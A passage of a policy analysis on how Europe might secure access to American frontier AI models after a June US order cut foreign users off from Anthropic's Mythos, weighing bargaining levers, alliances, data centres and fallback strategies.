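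CFG leans towards Europe building its own capacity before a takeoff begins, arguing that it could not build enough quickly afterwards. One of its twenty options is a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with enough computing to train European frontier models. Ginis and colleagues also start from the premise that AI models speed up the research that produces better ones, but they advise Europe to seek guaranteed access to American models instead. They add that a US government that reserved its best AI for Americans would be unlikely to sell foreigners the chips they need to compete. If they are right, Europe has little chance of developing competitive models of its own, however much it spends.

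Ginis and colleagues think a European laboratory has to compete at the top, whereas a reader who disagreed with Grimm wanted Europe to "throw everything at it" even if its models stayed some steps behind. Such a laboratory could be worth its cost as insurance against a cut-off, even if it never caught up with the leaders. The insurance is most useful if progress is steady, because the European model then stays close enough to be a tolerable substitute. If self-improvement kept accelerating progress, a model that stayed six months behind would be a worse substitute every year.

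## Can Europe secure lasting access by bargaining?

Europe can probably bargain for shorter and narrower cut-offs, but not for a guarantee that would hold if Washington became alarmed about security. In 2026, European officials asked for assured access to American models. By early December they had received no public commitment, although the EU had since joined an American-led supply-chain alliance.

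The expected harm of a cut-off is its likelihood multiplied by its duration and its cost per year. Better European models reduce the cost, while bargaining can reduce the likelihood and the duration. In the starting case used earlier, a cut-off costs the EU about €36 billion a year. With a 10% chance each year of a six-month cut-off, the expected harm is €1.8 billion a year. An agreement that halved the chance and limited any cut-off to one month would reduce that to €150 million a year.

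### Would Washington do it again?

Washington's motives are a better guide to the chance of another order than the number of past orders, which is almost no help. One known order in the eight months since Anthropic announced Mythos is statistically compatible with any rate from one every 26 years to eight a year.

Reiners sees the June order as an improvised reaction to a security report and argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive options than ordering America's most profitable companies to stop selling. Washington also needs European help to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals. It wants allies to build on American technology, but fear of a "kill switch" discourages them from doing so.

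In July Axios described frontier models, chips and data centres as new instruments of American influence. On this view, the administration values allies for their help in winning the AI race. President Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe "has to be very careful".

Both accounts can be right, because Reiners explains why officials issued the order and Axios describes what they can do with the power it revealed. But the two problems need different remedies. Nothing Europe did caused the June order, so no European threat would have deterred it. Europe needs procedures agreed in advance for another security scare, such as a notice period and exemptions for named public bodies. Threats and mutual dependence are useful against deliberate pressure, which the US hasn't yet applied.

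A sudden shutdown of a model already on sale now seems less likely than in June, because developers give the government earlier access for testing. Officials who find a problem before release can ask the developer to delay the model or choose its first customers carefully. Europeans would then get the model late and have no order to protest against.

It is also unclear who could make a binding promise. The State Department runs the alliance talks, but the Commerce Department issues is-informed letters, so an assurance from State would not stop Commerce from sending another letter. In November BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its new rule on renting out chips, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

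US officials also argue that countries gain by relying on American AI. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg predicts that if dozens of governments each had a national champion, these companies would all copy last year's products in markets too small to sustain them. He thinks a country gains more from what its firms learn by using AI than from owning a model that will be obsolete within a year. His example is 5G, where American companies bought network equipment from allies and concentrated on the software that runs over it.

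Helberg criticizes the United Nations and national AI plans in general, and he doesn't name Europe. His economic point is similar to Bruegel's advice to concentrate on applications. His 5G comparison is weaker, because the allied suppliers, including Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia, didn't suddenly stop serving American networks. Buying from a partner is sensible if the partner keeps delivering, but Helberg doesn't mention the June order, which is the main reason Europeans doubt that the United States will.

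### European revenue

Europe is a large market for American laboratories. If it provides a sixth of Anthropic's revenue, the company earns about $11 billion a year there, and losing those sales for 18 days would cost it about $550 million. Anthropic and its investors would lobby hard against an order that blocked those sales.

But the officials who sign the order don't bear that cost. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic in June and shut down the company's best product anyway. If Anthropic's European customers switched to OpenAI, the United States as a whole would lose very little. European revenue therefore deters an order covering every American developer much more than an order against one, and the broader order would also hurt Europe most.

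Shamir cites Nvidia, which for a time could sell chips to China because China was such an important market. A reader replied that China's importance delayed the controls but didn't repeal them. The example suggests that revenue can delay restrictions, which still helps a company that needs time to test a second model.

### Data centres on European soil

American laboratories are short of computing power. Shamir reports that Anthropic tightened its limits for paying users at peak hours in March 2026, and that by May it had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at a data centre owned by its competitor xAI. He expects a laboratory that depends on European data centres, staff and customers to treat Europe as a partner.

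In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, the legal scholar Barczentewicz argues that a cut-off would directly harm Americans if European data centres served American customers as well as European ones. He thinks that would deter the US government more than lost foreign sales would.

The reader who answered Shamir also objected to the data-centre argument. The June order applied to Anthropic as a company, including its foreign employees in the United States, so Anthropic would have to obey even if all its computers were in Europe. European ownership of the data centres wouldn't change this, because Anthropic would still provide the model. American law also reaches the chips. The November rule imposes obligations on foreign data centres that hold American chips, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule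 doesn't ban those chips in allied countries.

The objection is right about control, and it also exposes a gap in Barczentewicz's argument. An order like the one in June bars foreign users but lets data centres abroad keep running. A data centre in Frankfurt could stop serving Germans and still serve customers in Ohio, so Americans would be harmed only if a European government retaliated by restricting the data centre. That would break contracts and deter other investors. Governments might threaten this in a long dispute, but probably not over an 18-day shutdown.

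Hosting data centres still gives American companies property in Europe that they want to protect and European officials something to offer. But building enough data centres is difficult. In Barczentewicz's view, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would limit permit times to about a year but leave environmental reviews in place and create no right to a grid connection. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* adds that European data centres depend heavily on bank loans. In the United States, developers can also sell bonds backed by data-centre income, a market that is only beginning in Europe.

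### ASML and trade measures

ASML's machines are Europe's most powerful bargaining asset, but probably also the hardest to use as leverage. If the Dutch government stopped exports, chipmakers couldn't expand production of the most advanced processors. They would keep running their existing machines, so the shortage would build slowly unless ASML also withheld maintenance and spare parts.

Most of these chipmakers are in Taiwan and South Korea, so an export ban would harm friendly countries before it harmed the US, and it would reduce Europe's own chip supply. ASML also depends on American technology, including light sources developed in San Diego, which the US could restrict in retaliation. The threat is therefore far too large for a dispute over one model, but it might be credible if the US cut Europe off from all American models and chips, because Europe would then have less to lose.

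Control of ASML also rests with one member state, the Netherlands. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the country as a member of the American-led alliance, in which the EU was then only a guest. The paper argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining position.

Trade measures are easier to scale. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows tariffs, restrictions on services and exclusion from public contracts. It defines coercion as a foreign government's attempt to use trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The June order included no demand for a policy change, so it probably wouldn't have qualified. The procedure is also slow, since the Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case and a qualified majority of member states must then agree that coercion has taken place.

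The EU would also struggle to make threats of retaliation credible. In July 2025 it accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports instead of retaliating. It relies on the United States for defence, which makes many member states reluctant to escalate. Reiners notes that France and Germany have proposed a faster trade tool but want to use it against Chinese goods.

### Acting with other countries

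The June order also cut off Canadians, Japanese, Koreans and Britons. Shamir argues that the affected countries could gain leverage by acting together, since the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Britain has much of the world's capacity for testing AI. He suggests common rules for public purchasing and joint projects modelled on the Eurofighter, the combat aircraft that several European governments bought together.

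Such a coalition would be vulnerable to separate deals. Each member would want guaranteed access for itself, and Washington could offer it to whichever government left the group first. A scheme that ranks allies by trust would encourage such deals.

On November 15 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories promised to protect sensitive technologies and created working groups on supply chains, AI security and other subjects. These three countries can still cooperate with Europe, but they have shown they won't wait for Europe before making arrangements with Washington.

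Britain is also negotiating with Brussels. Fakti.bg's *Britain wants privileged access to EU AI market*, citing the Daily Telegraph, reports that the British government wanted British companies to count as trusted suppliers under the EU's planned purchasing rules so that Britain would depend less on American technology. The government expected to raise this at a summit on November 20.

Canada is outside the American alliance, which gives it more reason to work with the EU. Critics cited by Bean in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* regard Canada's omission as a flaw. Reiners describes the EU and Canada as joining forces to strengthen their bargaining position and explore alternatives to American AI. Their leaders met in Montreal at the end of October, according to a photo caption in Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney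 was due in Dublin two weeks later for his second invitation as a guest of the European Political Community, according to Carolan's *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (2026).

Canada and the EU could buy models and data centres together, and the merger of Canada's Cohere with Germany's Aleph Alpha already links their developers. But neither has a model that matches the leading American ones, so a partnership would give them a better fallback if they lost access to American models, but not an equal substitute.

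*How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková et al., 2026) maps the EU's AI cooperation with twelve countries and concludes that Europe is behind in AI but sought after as a partner. Having many partners helps with research and sales, but it gives Europe leverage over Washington only if those partners would accept some harm to their own interests to help it.

### What Europe has obtained so far

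Four days after the June order, the EU and the United States were discussing a "trusted partner" scheme around the G7 summit in Évian, according to a Financial Times report cited in Nieuws.nl's *EU en VS bespreken toegangsregeling tot geavanceerde AI, meldt FT* (2026). The scheme would give the closest US allies privileged access to frontier models. Neither side has published such a scheme.

The Commission then signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, June 25, 2026). Reiners reports that France had dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy US chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the senior EU official who went to Washington to sign, had made guaranteed access to chips and models his top request, but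 he returned without it.

The EU thus protected some of its freedom over ASML but gave its support before securing anything on models. The loss is limited because the declaration isn't binding and Europe can still withhold practical cooperation.

European bodies had not settled their access to Mythos by July either. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been promised access just before the order. After the controls ended, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios. Having a second American supplier therefore gave the EU some protection against an order aimed at one company.

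An EU delegation was in the United States at the time to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier insisted that European legislation was not up for negotiation. This limits the possible deals, because looser European rules are one of the main things the Trump administration wants.

The same conflict came up over the San Francisco Declaration in November. European governments objected to vague definitions, the American term "superintelligence" and risks to the EU's freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l’UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA* adds that they feared Washington would use a working group on "pro-innovation" rules to put pressure on the EU's AI law. Four days before the ceremony, the governments authorised the Commission to negotiate,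 but the EU did not sign that day.

Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* predicted that the EU would sign the declaration within days, together with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. Signatories would get information and a seat in the working groups, but no right to access models. The declaration recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but does not oblige anyone to provide it.

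A more modest promise might be easier to get and more useful. Washington could agree to consult allies before restricting a model, exempt their cybersecurity agencies and give existing customers 90 days to switch. The November chip rule gives companies a 90-day transition, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes in June. A published rule could still be repealed, as BIS did with the AI Diffusion Rule less than two years after issuing it. But officials would have to break their commitment publicly, which is harder than restricting access by private letter.

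### Buying access, building models or keeping a fallback

Oxford researcher Paul Röttger doubts that Europe can compete at the frontier. According to The Decoder, he wants it to secure access to American models through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Shamir wants Europe to work with American companies and also develop its own models and chips, because doing only one would leave it too exposed. Barczentewicz would combine mutual dependence with the use of open-weight models for work that doesn't need the best models.

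| Strategy | Protects best against | Protects least against |
|---|---|---|
| Buying access | Late releases, unequal treatment of allies and long cut-offs | A sudden order, and models that laboratories keep for themselves |
| Building European models | A long cut-off from every American developer | A rapidly growing gap, or the loss of American chips |
| Keeping open-weight fallbacks | The sudden loss of a model already in use | The loss of frontier cyber tools, or an end to new open releases |

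An access agreement and stronger European models partly substitute for each other as insurance. In the example at the start of this section, European models that halved the gap would cut the expected harm by three-quarters. This would save €1.35 billion a year without an agreement, but only about €110 million with one, assuming the US honours it. If there were a 30% chance that the agreement had no effect, the expected harm would be about €645 million a year, and the models would reduce it by about €480 million.

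In a negotiation, by contrast, a better fallback lets Europe buy access for less. Suppose a deal is worth a combined €60 billion a year to the two sides, and without it Europe would get €10 billion from its own models and the American side would get nothing. If they split the €50 billion gain equally, Europe ends up with €35 billion. A fallback worth €20 billion would raise that to €40 billion, even if Europe never used it. Real talks are more complicated, because US officials control exports, not the companies that want the sales.

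The strategies compete for chips and electricity, since a data centre that Europe rents to Anthropic to gain leverage can't also train Mistral's next model. In October, mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026) reported that European politicians had been leaning towards using models rather than building them. Two companies took opposing positions, each defending its own business. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal-software company Legora, called hopes of a competitive European frontier laboratory wishful thinking. Mistral called the retreat from building models a strategic mistake because much of the value stays with the companies that build them.

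Purchasing rules can create another conflict. The draft Cloud and AI Development Act would let suppliers from recognised countries serve some sensitive public uses otherwise reserved for European suppliers, but one condition would rule out countries that "impede the provision of state-of-the-art technologies". *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* points out that, read literally, this disqualifies any country that uses export controls. Barczentewicz thinks the rules would give up the best AI in defence and intelligence, where Europe needs it most. A sudden cut-off would also do the most damage there, so defence and intelligence bodies need a working European or open-weight system even if they also buy American models. Because the act is still a draft, the Commission could offer the United States recognition in return for a commitment not to interrupt service.

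Open-weight fallbacks could also cause friction because the best ones are Chinese, and Washington wants its allies to avoid Chinese technology. The November chip rule doesn't prevent a European firm from running a downloaded Chinese model for itself. But the US might ask Europe to stop using these models as part of a future access agreement. Doing so would remove the fallback that protects Europe if the agreement fails.

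The strategies also differ in how long they take. A company can prepare an open-weight model in weeks and negotiate a second supply contract in months. Data centres and competitive European models take years to build, so they can't protect anyone from a US restriction imposed next spring.
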